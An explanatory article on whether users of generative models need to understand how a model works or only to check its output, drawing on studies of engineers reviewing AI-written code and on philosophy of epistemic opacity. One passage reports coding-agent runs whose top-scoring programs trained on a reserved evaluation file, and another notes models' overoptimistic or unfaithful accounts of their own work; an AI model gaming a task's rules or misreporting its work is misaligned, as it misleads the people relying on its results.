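# Trusting the output of generative models: understanding how the model works versus checking what it produces

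## What it means to trust, explain or verify a generated output

A generative model is an AI system that produces an artifact, such as a program, an essay or a mathematical proof, rather than a label or a score. Its users have to decide whether to act on the output, but they can't follow how the model produced it, and for the most part neither can its makers. One response is to ask for a better understanding of the model before accepting anything from it. Another is to check the output itself by reading it, testing it, comparing it with a source or proving it correct. Software engineers, researchers who study how people use computers, and philosophers disagree about which of these a reasonable user needs, partly because different writers use the words "trust", "explanation" and "verification" to mean different things.

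In an invented example, an engineer is working on a Java app that friends use to share expenses. She needs a function that divides a sum of money among a number of people, in whole cents, so that the shares add up to the sum exactly. She asks a language model for the function and gets back eight lines of code. The code divides the total by the number of people, drops the fraction, and hands out the leftover cents one at a time, starting with the first person on the list. For 100 cents and three people, it returns 34, 33 and 33. She now has to decide whether to merge the function into her team's shared codebase, which handles customers' money.

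The function splits some refunds incorrectly. A refund is a negative sum, and Java's integer division rounds towards zero, so splitting a refund of 100 cents three ways leaves a remainder of minus one. The loop that hands out leftover cents then never runs, and the three refunds of 33 cents add up to one cent too little. She can find this defect by reading the code carefully or by testing a refund.

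### How a language model writes code

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words and, in code, also brackets and operators. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then samples one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The bill-splitting function is about a hundred tokens long, generated one at a time in this way.

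The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that its makers adjusted during training. None of these numbers is a written rule such as "give the leftover cents to the first person". The intermediate results are numbers too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a model's internal state as lists of raw numbers, "opaque to a human reader", and presents a tool that puts them into words.

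Generative models are only partly opaque. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) offers the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most single neurons, the small computing units inside a network. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that neurons are predictable and that a short description usually fits them. Understanding single neurons is still some way from being able to read a whole network like a program. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand model mechanisms fully, but Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that the team's priorities have shifted substantially towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

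Because of the sampling step, the same request can yield different code each time. Another run might give the odd cent to the last person, or handle refunds correctly. Some models let the user set a parameter called temperature, which makes the sampling more or less random. At zero, the sampler always takes the most likely token. OpenAI's GPT-5 does not offer this setting, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points out. Even at zero, outputs vary in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that engineers sent a model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

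The cause is that computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change a result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, while subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. On a shared server, the order depends on how many other requests the machine is processing. When the engineers kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the software ran more slowly. This repeatability would not have helped with the refund, because the engineer would have received the same defect every time.

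How much the output varies between runs depends on the task. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports on 50 repeats of the same prompt, where each leading model's versions differed only in details such as variable names and comments. Longer tasks leave more room for variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, studied coding agents, which are language models inside programs that let them read files, run commands and try again. They collected 60,000 runs on 500 programming tasks, with ten runs per task for each setup. Runs with the same task and setup often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and ended in different solution strategies.

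### Three things a user might understand

Someone who says the engineer ought to understand the AI before she merges its code could mean that she should know how language models work in general, why this model produced these eight lines in response to her request, or what the eight lines do.

The engineer could have any of these without the others. A machine-learning researcher who never learned Java may know the model's architecture in detail but not know what the generated code does with a refund. The engineer may know what the function returns for every input and still believe that a language model is a kind of search engine. Programmers often work with code from a colleague who left years ago. They can't ask him why he wrote it that way, but what the code does doesn't depend on his reasons.

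It is rarer to know only why a model gave an output, because few tools provide that explanation. In a small example from interpretability research, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) traces one neuron in an open model that pushes the output towards the word "John" in two unrelated settings, a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. A reader who knows little about neural networks can follow that finding and learn part of the reason the model produced a particular word, but still has to look up whether the word is correct. Similarly, a perfect trace of how the model wrote the bill-splitting function might show that the loop resembles thousands of loops in the training text that handled only positive sums. That might prompt the engineer to look for a problem with refunds, but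 confirming it would require checking how the code behaves.

Reviewing the function therefore requires knowing what the code does and having a specification, which states what it is supposed to do. The reviewer does not need to know how language models work in general or why the model produced this output. Engineers may want more than the task requires, and IBM researchers explored this question in interviews in 2021.

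Explanations blur the distinction, because a model can write about the code and about itself in the same paragraph. If it writes that the function gives leftover cents to the first people on the list, the engineer can check that claim against the code, but she has nothing to check against if it writes that it chose this method for fairness. The second claim is a self-explanation, which Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, define as a model's own justification of its outputs. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and a fluent one can be unfaithful without any outward sign. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, built a review assistant that had to write its reasons before its verdict, to keep the two consistent, but they concede that this does not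 guarantee faithfulness.

### Trust, reliance and what they rest on

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on pilots, plant operators and other users of automatic systems, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Trust is the expectation that the system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. It influences reliance but does not determine it, because time pressure, effort and self-confidence also play a part. An engineer with a release due on Friday evening may merge a function she has doubts about, although in everyday speech merging the code counts as trusting it. Another may trust the model but write the function herself because that is quicker than describing it.

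Gao and colleagues measured both how much people trusted AI recommendations and how often they followed them. They showed 34 people with programming experience a set of proposed code changes, each with an AI recommendation to accept or reject it. Trust, measured by questionnaire, averaged 3.99 out of 5 when the recommendation came with comments and detailed explanations, 3.77 with comments only and 3.41 with neither. Participants followed the recommendation most often, in 89.22 percent of cases, when they saw comments only. The difference in trust between the two versions with comments could be due to chance, so the study suggests but does not establish that people can trust a recommendation more without following it more often. The study's agreement rate also does not measure good judgment, because it includes cases where participants followed a wrong recommendation.

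Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Overreliance is excessive trust expressed in behaviour, when people accept wrong outputs. Merging the refund defect would be an example.

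Calibrated trust requires an accurate sense of how well a model does each kind of task, not just how well it does on average. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 short functions right but only 65 of 100 changes that touch several files. An engineer who expects 80 from both has the average right, but she underestimates the model on short functions and overestimates it on the larger changes. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, which means that it does not follow the system's ability at each particular job. Even if it did, she could not tell from her confidence alone which five of the 100 short functions were wrong.

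Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and has done, including how reliably and how well it does it. Process is how the system operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the user is using it as they intended. By this last standard, someone who wants code has more reason to trust a model trained for programming than a customer-service chatbot, regardless of what either produces. Lee and See cite research suggesting that trust is fairly stable when it is based on several kinds of information but can be volatile when it is based on only one.

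Jacovi and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar distinction for AI between intrinsic and extrinsic trust. Intrinsic trust is based on the reasoning process, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. The user must understand the model's actual reasoning, and that reasoning must fit the user's prior idea of how to reason about the subject. A layman who can follow a small decision tree may still gain no intrinsic trust in it if he doesn't know what a sound decision in that field looks like. Extrinsic trust is based on observed behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses or a degree from a strict school. They call this "trust in the evaluation scheme", and it is only as reliable as the match between the evaluation cases and future ones. Extrinsic trust corresponds roughly to Lee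 and See's performance and intrinsic trust to their process, while purpose has no clear counterpart.

At present, the engineer mostly cannot have intrinsic trust, because she cannot see the model's true reasoning, which is the first condition. A plausible self-explanation meets only the second condition, so it can make her feel intrinsic trust without grounds for it. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the model's actual ability causes it, and they propose testing this by replacing the model with a worse one and seeing whether the user's trust falls. If the engineer trusts the model because its code is tidily formatted, her trust would fail the test, since a worse model can format its code just as tidily. Philosophers disagree over whether a good track record can justify trust in a process that nobody understands.

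### Checking an output and testing a model

An engineer can verify a generated function itself, or she can rely on the model's record in someone's earlier tests, which describes the model rather than that particular function. The record is usually a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known outcomes.

Bjarnason and colleagues show that a benchmark score can hide how inconsistently an agent solves the same task. One of their agents, built on a fairly small open model, solved 34.4 percent of tasks on an average attempt. With five attempts per task, it solved 52.9 percent at least once but only 15.5 percent all five times. The last two figures come from counting combinations of runs. For example, if an agent solves a task in six runs out of ten, a random pair of those runs contains at least one success with probability 39/45 and two successes with probability 15/45. Stronger agents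 fail much less often, but they may still fail a task they solved the day before. Individual results can also change while the overall score stays steady. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* describes three runs in which GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 requirements. The success rate stayed close to 96 percent each time, but the number of valid test cases changed from run to run for ten of the requirements.

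A system's good record does not guarantee that a particular output is sound. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes an experiment in which six pairings of coding agent and model each tried to improve a program that predicts flight delays, 52 times under the same settings. Results typically varied more between runs of the same pairing than between the averages of the six pairings. In ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, the delivered program broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on a file reserved for evaluation. A user who chose the best-scoring program would therefore have picked one that broke the rules, even knowing that 97 percent of runs followed them.

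Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka caught the offenders by tracing where the data went in the code of every delivered program. They made no claim about the agents' intent and needed no theory of the models. With the offenders excluded, the best of three attempts was reliably better than a single one, so the check made the erratic agents more useful. The scores were still not safe to extrapolate, because the programs kept only a third of their improvement on flights from a later year.

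When the engineer verifies the function, she relies on the check instead of the model, and checks differ in what they can establish. She can test the function by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the correct ones. A colleague can review the change by reading it before it enters the codebase. She can also prove by logic that the code meets its specification for every input the specification covers, with a small program called a proof checker confirming each step. Her request said that the shares must add up exactly but didn't say who gets the odd cent, so none of the three checks could find the function wrong on that point.

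## What software engineers say they need before accepting generated code

In 2021, when few programmers had used a model that writes code, researchers at IBM asked 11 of the company's software engineers what they would need before accepting such a model's output (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2021, *Perfection Not Required?*). The hour-long interviews were about a model that translates code from Java to Python for use in application modernization, which means moving old software to newer languages and platforms. One participant worked on an application older than he was. Much of this software has no documentation, and the people who wrote it have left.

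When TransCoder's developers tested the model on translation from Java to Python, its first choice was correct in only 35 percent of cases, and at least one of its top 25 translations was correct in 68.7 percent. Weisz and colleagues wanted to know whether engineers would still find such an unreliable tool useful, so they showed every participant a real translation that contained faults. A mistake in a loop made the function return wrong values, and an error message contained an extra space, which came from the researchers' handling of the output. They warned participants only that the translation "may be imperfect".

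Each engineer saw the Java function and its translation in three versions of a simple editor, always in the same order. The first version showed only the code. The second marked low-probability tokens in red and showed a token's probability when the user pointed at it. The third added pop-up menus with alternative translations for some of the red passages. The alternatives came from beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial translations at each step, rather than just one as in ordinary sampling, and produces a ranked list.

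### Reviewing and testing before understanding

The engineers said they would review and test the model's code as they would a colleague's. One would be happy if five or six test cases gave the same output as the original code. Another said he trusted no code, whether written by a person or a model, without testing it. A software architect said at least one other person reviews all code his team puts into production, and he would need about the same level of trust in a translation tool.

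The interviewers also asked whether it was important to understand how the model had produced the translation. "Personally? I don't care," one engineer answered. Another said they would be very happy with it even if it were magic. A third was a little curious but thought he might prefer not to know. Weisz and colleagues summed up these answers by saying that the engineers accepted the code by verifying it rather than by understanding how the model produced it.

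Software engineering already assumes that people who write code make mistakes, and it has built code review and testing around that assumption. Code from an unreliable model could go through the same process, so the engineers were not being careless. But the interviews did not establish that the checks they had in mind were good enough. Five or six test cases would have missed the refund defect in the bill-splitting function if they all used positive sums, and most people testing a function for sharing expenses would probably start with positive sums.

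One participant said that engineers who convert individual pieces of code did not need to know how the AI worked, but that the architects in charge of the whole project did, because they were responsible for making it happen. He did not say how architects would use that knowledge. A plausible reason for the difference is that an engineer can check one function at a time, while an architect has to decide whether to send thousands through the tool, and so needs some idea of which kinds it will get wrong.

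### When the tool reports on itself

The red marks in the second version confused many participants. Nobody had told them that a neural network produced the translation, and many assumed the tool followed fixed rules. If a rule-based translator has a rule for a line of code, it applies that rule, so there seems to be no reason for uncertainty. One engineer could not see why a bracket was marked as uncertain. Another said he would have written one of the marked lines with complete confidence, since its syntax was correct.

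TransCoder's figures instead measured how probable each token was compared with the alternatives. Python often has two good ways to write a loop. If the model gives each about half the probability, both will look doubtful even though neither is wrong. The marks were less confusing to participants who understood that the model was probabilistic.

Six of the 11 engineers were sceptical of the highlights at first. The alternative translations helped, because they showed that the highlights marked places where the model had more than one way to write the code. Two engineers then found the logic error while reviewing the alternatives. One of them worked out that the variable i served as an index and realised that "d[i] = i" was wrong and the alternative was right.

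Weisz and colleagues treat the alternatives as a kind of explanation, and the alternatives did explain the red marks. It is harder to argue that the engineer found the error because he understood the model. Information from the model helped him see where to look, but he then compared two pieces of Python and judged them by what the function had to do, which is a check on the output. Everyone saw the alternatives last, after studying the same code twice, so familiarity may have helped too.

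The order of the questions also affects how much we can conclude from the "I don't care" answers. The interviewers asked whether understanding mattered when they discussed the first version, which gave the engineers only code. Some engineers asked for explanations when they got to the second version, and one wanted a link explaining why the model was only 42 percent confident. People who had little interest in the mechanics became interested once the tool displayed figures they could not interpret. Researchers have since tested confidence highlights in experiments.

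The study is small, and all 11 participants worked for the same company as the interviewers. None had encountered a code-generating AI before, so they were predicting how they would treat one. They also had nothing at stake, since they didn't have to merge or maintain the translated code. Weisz and colleagues therefore describe their results as attitudes and caution against applying them to other kinds of output, such as designs for molecules. Interviews with so few people can show that some engineers hold a view and why, but not how common it is.

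### What engineers would ask about a model

In *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), an overlapping IBM team, asked what people would want to know about a model rather than whether they needed to understand it. They held nine online workshops with 43 employees of a large technology company, most of whom had worked with AI. Three workshops covered translating code, three covered completing it automatically and three covered generating it from a description in English. In each, participants looked at real output from TransCoder or GitHub Copilot, an early commercial coding assistant, and imagined being Alex, an engineer who had to work with the tool. They wrote the questions Alex would ask on virtual sticky notes, grouped them and voted for the most important.

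The researchers sorted the questions into 11 kinds, listed here from the most to the least frequent.

| Kind of question | What participants wanted to know |
| --- | --- |
| Input | What the model can take, and how specific a request has to be |
| Output | What it can produce, for example whether it also writes tests |
| How it works | How the model generates code in general |
| Performance | How correct the code is, and how long the model takes |
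| How to | How to change a request to get better code |
| Control | Which preferences a user can set |
| Why or why not | Why the model gave this output, or failed to give another |
| Data | What code its makers trained it on, and where that came from |
| System requirements and impact | What hardware it needs, and where its use is allowed |
| Limitations | Which situations it does not cover |
| What if | What it would return if the input were different |

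Questions about input made up about 16 percent of the total. Like the questions about how to improve a request and what a user can control, they are about steering the model. One participant, for example, asked whether to write small functions with clear names or long descriptions of complex ones. That participant wanted better code and was not yet deciding whether to accept any. Questions about why the model had produced a particular output ranked seventh and mostly came up when the output was surprising or suspicious.

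The third-place ranking of questions about how the model works need not contradict the 2021 interviews. Writing a question on a sticky note takes little effort, and the exercise called for as many as possible. The workshops could not establish whether anyone would have refused the code without an answer. Some of the engineers interviewed in 2021 were curious too. One said he might want to look into what the AI was doing so that he could prepare his code better for translation, but that reason has little to do with trusting a finished output.

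Sun and colleagues then showed participants four possible features, the first of which was a page of documentation about the model. When asked what the page should contain, participants most often mentioned examples and tutorials. Explanations of how the model operates ranked ninth out of 12 categories, below the model's performance, the quality of its code and the programming languages it supports.

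Two further features offered information about a particular output. One put a wavy underline beneath lines the model was uncertain about. Participants thought this would draw their attention to weak code, but they also wanted to see alternatives, learn the reason for the uncertainty or run the uncertain code on its own. The other, an attention display, let users select some generated code and see which earlier text had most influenced it. Participants liked the idea mainly because they could then change that part of the input and try again.

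The last feature would show how colleagues used the same model. Participants wanted to learn how others had tested it and what mistakes they had run into. Some always wanted to know whether a person or the AI had written a piece of code, partly to know who was accountable for it. Four years later, that concern was prominent in a survey of code reviewers.

### From writing code to reviewing it

The interviews and workshops did not involve observing people use generated code in their work. In *Better Together?* (2022), Weisz, Muller and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to see whether flawed translations would help. The 32 participants worked at the researchers' company and knew both Java and Python. Each participant translated a trie, which is a tree that stores words letter by letter, and a priority queue, which always hands out the most urgent item first, into Python. They had 30 minutes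 for each data structure, and for one of the two they also received translations by TransCoder.

The researchers randomly assigned which task came with AI support, which data structure came first, whether a participant received one translation or five, and whether the translations were of better or worse quality. They deliberately set more work than anyone could finish in half an hour. Afterwards they corrected every file until it passed a set of tests, and counted the errors they had to fix. They also calculated the share of methods (the separate functions that make up a data structure) that had worked without correction.

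Participants made fewer errors with the AI's translations, averaging 0.31 per line of code compared with 0.63 without them. With translations, 50.9 percent of their methods were correct, compared with 31.4 percent without. These figures exclude two people who gave up early when working alone because their Python was too weak. Both made good progress when they had a translation to start from.

Most of the gain, however, came from the model. TransCoder's translations contained 0.37 errors per line, and 47.1 percent of their methods were correct, so a participant could have beaten the average unaided result by copying a translation unchanged. Seventeen of the 32 participants ended with a lower error rate than the best translation they had received, six ended within the range of their translations, and nine did worse than the worst one. As a group, the participants reduced the error rate slightly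 but did not increase the share of correct methods.

Participants in this experiment could do what the engineers of 2021 said they would do, with mixed results. Many never ran their code, although doing so would have exposed many of the errors. Time pressure may explain some of this, since several spent much of the half hour reading. The only measured factor that predicted who would improve on the AI was how recently a person had used Python. Familiarity with the language helped them judge the output, but the experiment did not test whether familiarity with the model would also have helped.

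With AI support, participants left out less code and carried over less Java into Python. But mistranslated statements, such as a wrong condition or array lookup, rose from about 110 of 946 errors (11.8 percent) to about 280 of 763 (36.8 percent), though participants with AI also completed more of the code and so had more room for such mistakes. These errors are easy to overlook. One participant described a translation that had turned "size - 1" into "size", and thought an untrained reader skimming the code might miss it.

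Participants described coding with the AI as a different task from coding without it. One compared coding without the AI to building on an empty site and coding with it to repairing someone's buggy old program. Another called the work with the AI proofreading. Participants felt that the translations made the task easier and faster, but their ratings of effort and mental demand on a standard questionnaire did not differ reliably with and without AI support. Some stopped looking at the original Java, and one doubted that the AI had helped him understand the code at all.

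People given five translations produced code of about the same quality as people given one, but rated the task as more frustrating (9.1 against 4.9 on a 20-point scale) and more mentally demanding (14.1 against 10.4). In 2021, engineers had found the alternatives useful. One likely reason for the difference is that the earlier editor offered alternatives only for particular passages, while the experiment gave participants five complete files and left them to find the differences.

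Weisz and colleagues concluded in 2022 that participants "strongly needed to *understand* the model's operation and outputs", which fits poorly with the earlier finding. They report that participants asked themselves why the AI had translated a statement in a certain way, and which lines of Python corresponded to which lines of Java. People ask much the same questions when reading a colleague's code. These questions are largely about the output, and answering the second doesn't require understanding the model. Nobody in the experiment received an explanation of how the model works, so the experiment cannot show whether one would have improved their work.

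### Human-written and AI-written pull requests

Generated code has since become ordinary. In 2025, the annual developer survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, drew 49,009 responses from 166 countries. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 84 percent of respondents used AI tools in their development work or planned to, up from 76 percent a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43 to 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. The title of Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reflects both trends.

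These figures describe Stack Overflow users, who Our World in Data warns are not a random sample of developers. In 2026, Stack Overflow expanded its question about AI use to cover AI agents as well as tools, so the newer figures on use are not exactly comparable with the older ones. A question about trust in accuracy also covers only how good the code is, not what would persuade a developer to accept a particular piece of it.

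Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked about that decision in detail in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. They surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase submitted for review before merging. Unlike the engineers of 2021, most of these practitioners had first-hand experience of the work, and almost half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Each respondent answered matching questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI.

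| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial trust is high or very high | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Initial trust is low or very low | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Enough to approve: tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Enough to approve: the reviewer can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Enough to approve: an explanation from the author or prompter | 15.9% | 8.8% |
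| If part of the change stays uncertain: block it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| If part of the change stays uncertain: approve it and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Stops the review: unclear ownership | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Stops the review: missing or weak tests | 47.7% | 46.9% |

Rahman and colleagues found that 64.9 percent of respondents initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, 24.3 percent trusted both equally, and 10.9 percent trusted AI-written changes more. Experience as a developer or reviewer made no clear difference to this gap, and having reviewed many AI-written changes narrowed it slightly at most.

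The engineers in 2021 expected to review generated code as they would a colleague's. These reviewers still use the same kinds of checks for both, about three per change, but they rely on them differently. More of them run or inspect the tests when the code comes from an AI (65.0 percent, against 52.1 percent when it comes from a person), yet fewer consider good tests sufficient grounds for approving AI code. These answers are compatible because a test can help a reviewer investigate a change without covering everything that matters. If an AI wrote both the code and its tests, both may contain the same mistaken assumption. For example, a model that left refunds out of the bill-splitting function might also leave them out of the tests.

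More than half of the reviewers want to be able to reason through the critical cases themselves before they approve AI-written code. To do this, they need to understand the code rather than the model that wrote it. The reviewer of the bill-splitting function would have to work out what it does with a refund, a sum of zero, and more people than cents, and be satisfied with each result.

Few reviewers accepted an explanation as enough for approval, even when a human had written the change. The share was lower still for AI-written changes, though that difference could be due to chance. Of the reviewers, 70.9 percent ask a human author for clarification, but only 50.0 percent ask the person who prompted an AI. One respondent wrote that generated code has no author whose intent a reviewer can appeal to. Another said they trusted only the code itself, because language models' descriptions of their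 own work tend to be overoptimistic.

Many reviewers wanted a person who would answer for the code, which inspecting the code cannot provide. With human-written changes, 77.9 percent let the author's track record influence their initial trust. With AI-written changes, 57.5 percent considered the expertise of the person who prompted the tool, and only 32.3 percent considered the tool's reputation. The share who wanted a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" rose from 16.3 percent for human-written changes to 33.9 percent for AI-written ones. The share who wanted the name of a future maintainer stayed at around 13 percent, so reviewers apparently wanted more than a name.

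In their own words, 158 people explained why approving AI-written code is harder. The most frequent reason, at 40.5 percent, was that generated changes miss the context of the project, such as unwritten business rules. Others mentioned code that looks right but is wrong, uncertainty about whether the submitter understands the change, and the amount of code to read. None of the eight themes in the responses was the difficulty of knowing how a model computes its output. Some respondents did draw on a general idea of how the tools work, including one who pointed out that an AI usually has access to only a small part of a system. This knowledge can help reviewers decide where to look, as the alternative translations did for the engineers in 2021.

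The survey probably makes reviewers look somewhat stricter about AI-written code than they are. Respondents saw the human and AI versions of each question on the same page, with the human version first, which encourages them to contrast the two. They may also have pictured larger or riskier changes when they thought of AI. About half named the same grounds for approval in both cases. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which labelling a code revision as human or AI made no clear difference to whether 385 developers accepted it. Reviewers may believe they hold AI-written code to a higher standard but not do so when reviewing a particular change.

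### Checking without a reviewer

Professional teams normally require a second person to review a change before it is merged. Many scientists who write code for their own research have no such arrangement. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 written accounts by researchers, nearly all in the United States and most at universities. Each researcher described one recent task for which they had used an AI tool and how they decided whether its output was acceptable.

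Just over half (52.8 percent) said they had run the code. Another 22.5 percent had looked at its results, 19.4 percent had read the code and 16.2 percent had inspected a plot (some did more than one). Only 2.8 percent mentioned an automated set of tests, the same share had asked the AI to explain its code, and 2.0 percent had asked a colleague. These people, too, accepted output after checking it, but many checked only that the program ran without an error message or that its result looked reasonable. Those checks are weak safeguards in research, where people often write a program because they do not know the answer.

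The researchers counted only what respondents explicitly stated, so some people will have done more than they reported. The accounts also date from the summer of 2025, when most of the respondents were using ChatGPT. Coding agents that run and correct their own programs have since become common, so a program that runs without errors is now weaker evidence that a person has looked at it.

O'Brien and colleagues also asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that they could do the task alone, that the tool could do it, and that they could evaluate the result. Less experienced programmers rated the tool above themselves, and experienced ones did the reverse. Respondents' confidence in evaluating the output was not reliably related to the checks they reported making. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability. These correlations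 don't establish causes, but they suggest that a person's confidence in having checked the code properly is a poor indication of how they checked it.

In a survey of 410 developers by Liang and colleagues, cited by O'Brien and colleagues, the most common reasons for not using an AI's suggestions were that the code did not meet requirements and that the tool's output was hard to control. Neither reason was that developers could not see how the model arrived at its suggestion. Many questions in the 2022 workshops were also about steering the model.

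Surveys like these record which checks people choose but seldom why they consider them enough. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026), published in July, sets out a plan to find out through interviews with 20 to 50 professionals. The interviews will include laddering, in which the interviewer keeps asking why. For example, a programmer who refuses to let an AI review AI-written code might first say that she would lose track of what the code does and, after more questions, that she considers knowing this part of her professional integrity. The researchers also want to learn what people consider careful enough when a deadline is close. They have already surveyed 163 software professionals in Finland about whether they check AI-generated code differently from human-written code, and will report the results separately.

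## Arguments for and against trusting a process one does not understand

Several of the engineers IBM interviewed in 2021 were willing to accept code without knowing how the model had produced it. Philosophers had already asked whether accepting results in this way can be reasonable, beginning with computer simulations. A simulation of the climate or an epidemic involves far more steps than anyone could follow, yet scientists and governments act on the results.

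The philosopher Paul Humphreys called such processes epistemically opaque. He defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that bears on whether to believe the result, and as essentially opaque if human nature makes it impossible for the person to know them all. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) starts from this definition and takes "knowing" to mean that the person has access to each step and can check it. Someone who knows a processor's basic circuits could justify every step of a tiny program that displays "hello world", but nobody could do this for a language model. If a model uses ten billion weights for each token, the hundred tokens of the bill-splitting function require about a trillion multiplications, and checking one per second would take about 32,000 years.

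A sceptic can argue from opacity as follows:

1. A person is justified in believing the result of a process only if she can survey its steps.
2. Nobody can survey the steps of a large computation.
3. So nobody is justified in believing the result of one.

Humphreys did not draw this conclusion. In a 2004 passage quoted in the lecture slides *In defense of reliabilist epistemology*, he wrote that "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science". He added that working out a replacement would take a book of its own, but that the prospects were not hopeless.

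The sceptic's argument is weaker for generated code than for a simulation. Nobody can tell whether a predicted temperature for 2080 is right by looking at it. The engineer, however, can read all eight lines of her function, even though she cannot inspect the process that wrote them. She can therefore have reasons to believe the function is correct that don't depend on trusting the model. The argument becomes strong again when there is too much code to read, or when nobody reads it.

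### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek reject the requirement to survey the steps. Their alternative, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. If today's good cup came from a reliable machine, and not by luck from a bad one, tomorrow's will probably be good too, and the drinker does not have to know how the machine works.

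In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that people are justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it. On this account, an algorithm is reliable if most of its outputs are true, and evidence from outside the algorithm can establish this, so people can be justified without seeing how it got from input to output. This is in effect a theory of when extrinsic trust is warranted.

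For Durán, reliability is a tendency to give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not yet come up, rather than a record of past success. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes it similarly, as a disposition across the kinds of cases in which people use the system. Since nobody can observe a tendency directly, the theory relies on "reliability indicators". Durán and Formanek named four for simulations. They did not discuss generated code, so the last column gives only plausible counterparts.

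| Indicator | For a simulation | For generated code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification and validation | Checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements | Proving or testing that the code meets its specification |
| Robustness analysis | Seeing whether differently built simulations agree | Asking different models for the same function and comparing what the versions do |
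| History of successes and failures | Preferring methods that have worked before | Looking up how the model has done on similar tasks |
| Expert knowledge | Relying on people who know the subject and the methods | Having an engineer who knows the codebase review the change |

They consider verification and validation the stronger evidence and expert knowledge alone rather weak, because experts can be idiosyncratic. Durán later sorted the indicators into three broader types: technical performance, connection with established science, and scrutiny by wider communities through debate, testing and replication. No indicator guarantees reliability, and Durán leaves open how to weigh them when they conflict. The theory also does not specify how much evidence is enough.

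Durán included the connection with science because of cases like a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Using about 1,850 identity photographs, it scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than chance, which suggested it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone could be justified in believing a man is a criminal because this network classified him as one. What counts as a crime depends on law and social conditions, and the network has no connection with the disciplines that study them.

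The example is awkward for a theory that defines a reliable algorithm as one that is right most of the time. Durán doubts that the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set of photographs, and can reply that success on one set does not establish a general tendency. But that doubt comes from knowing something about crime and faces. Computational reliabilism therefore still requires people to understand the subject, even if they can ignore the model's mechanics. The engineer needs the same sort of knowledge to realise that a refund is a negative sum.

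Goldman's original theory doesn't require anyone to show that an indicator is reliable, but Durán and Formanek think that researchers who rely on a verification procedure should have reasons for doing so. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. The engineer might trust the function because it passed the tests, and trust the tests because a colleague who handles refunds wrote them. If the model wrote the tests, she would be relying on it to check its own output.

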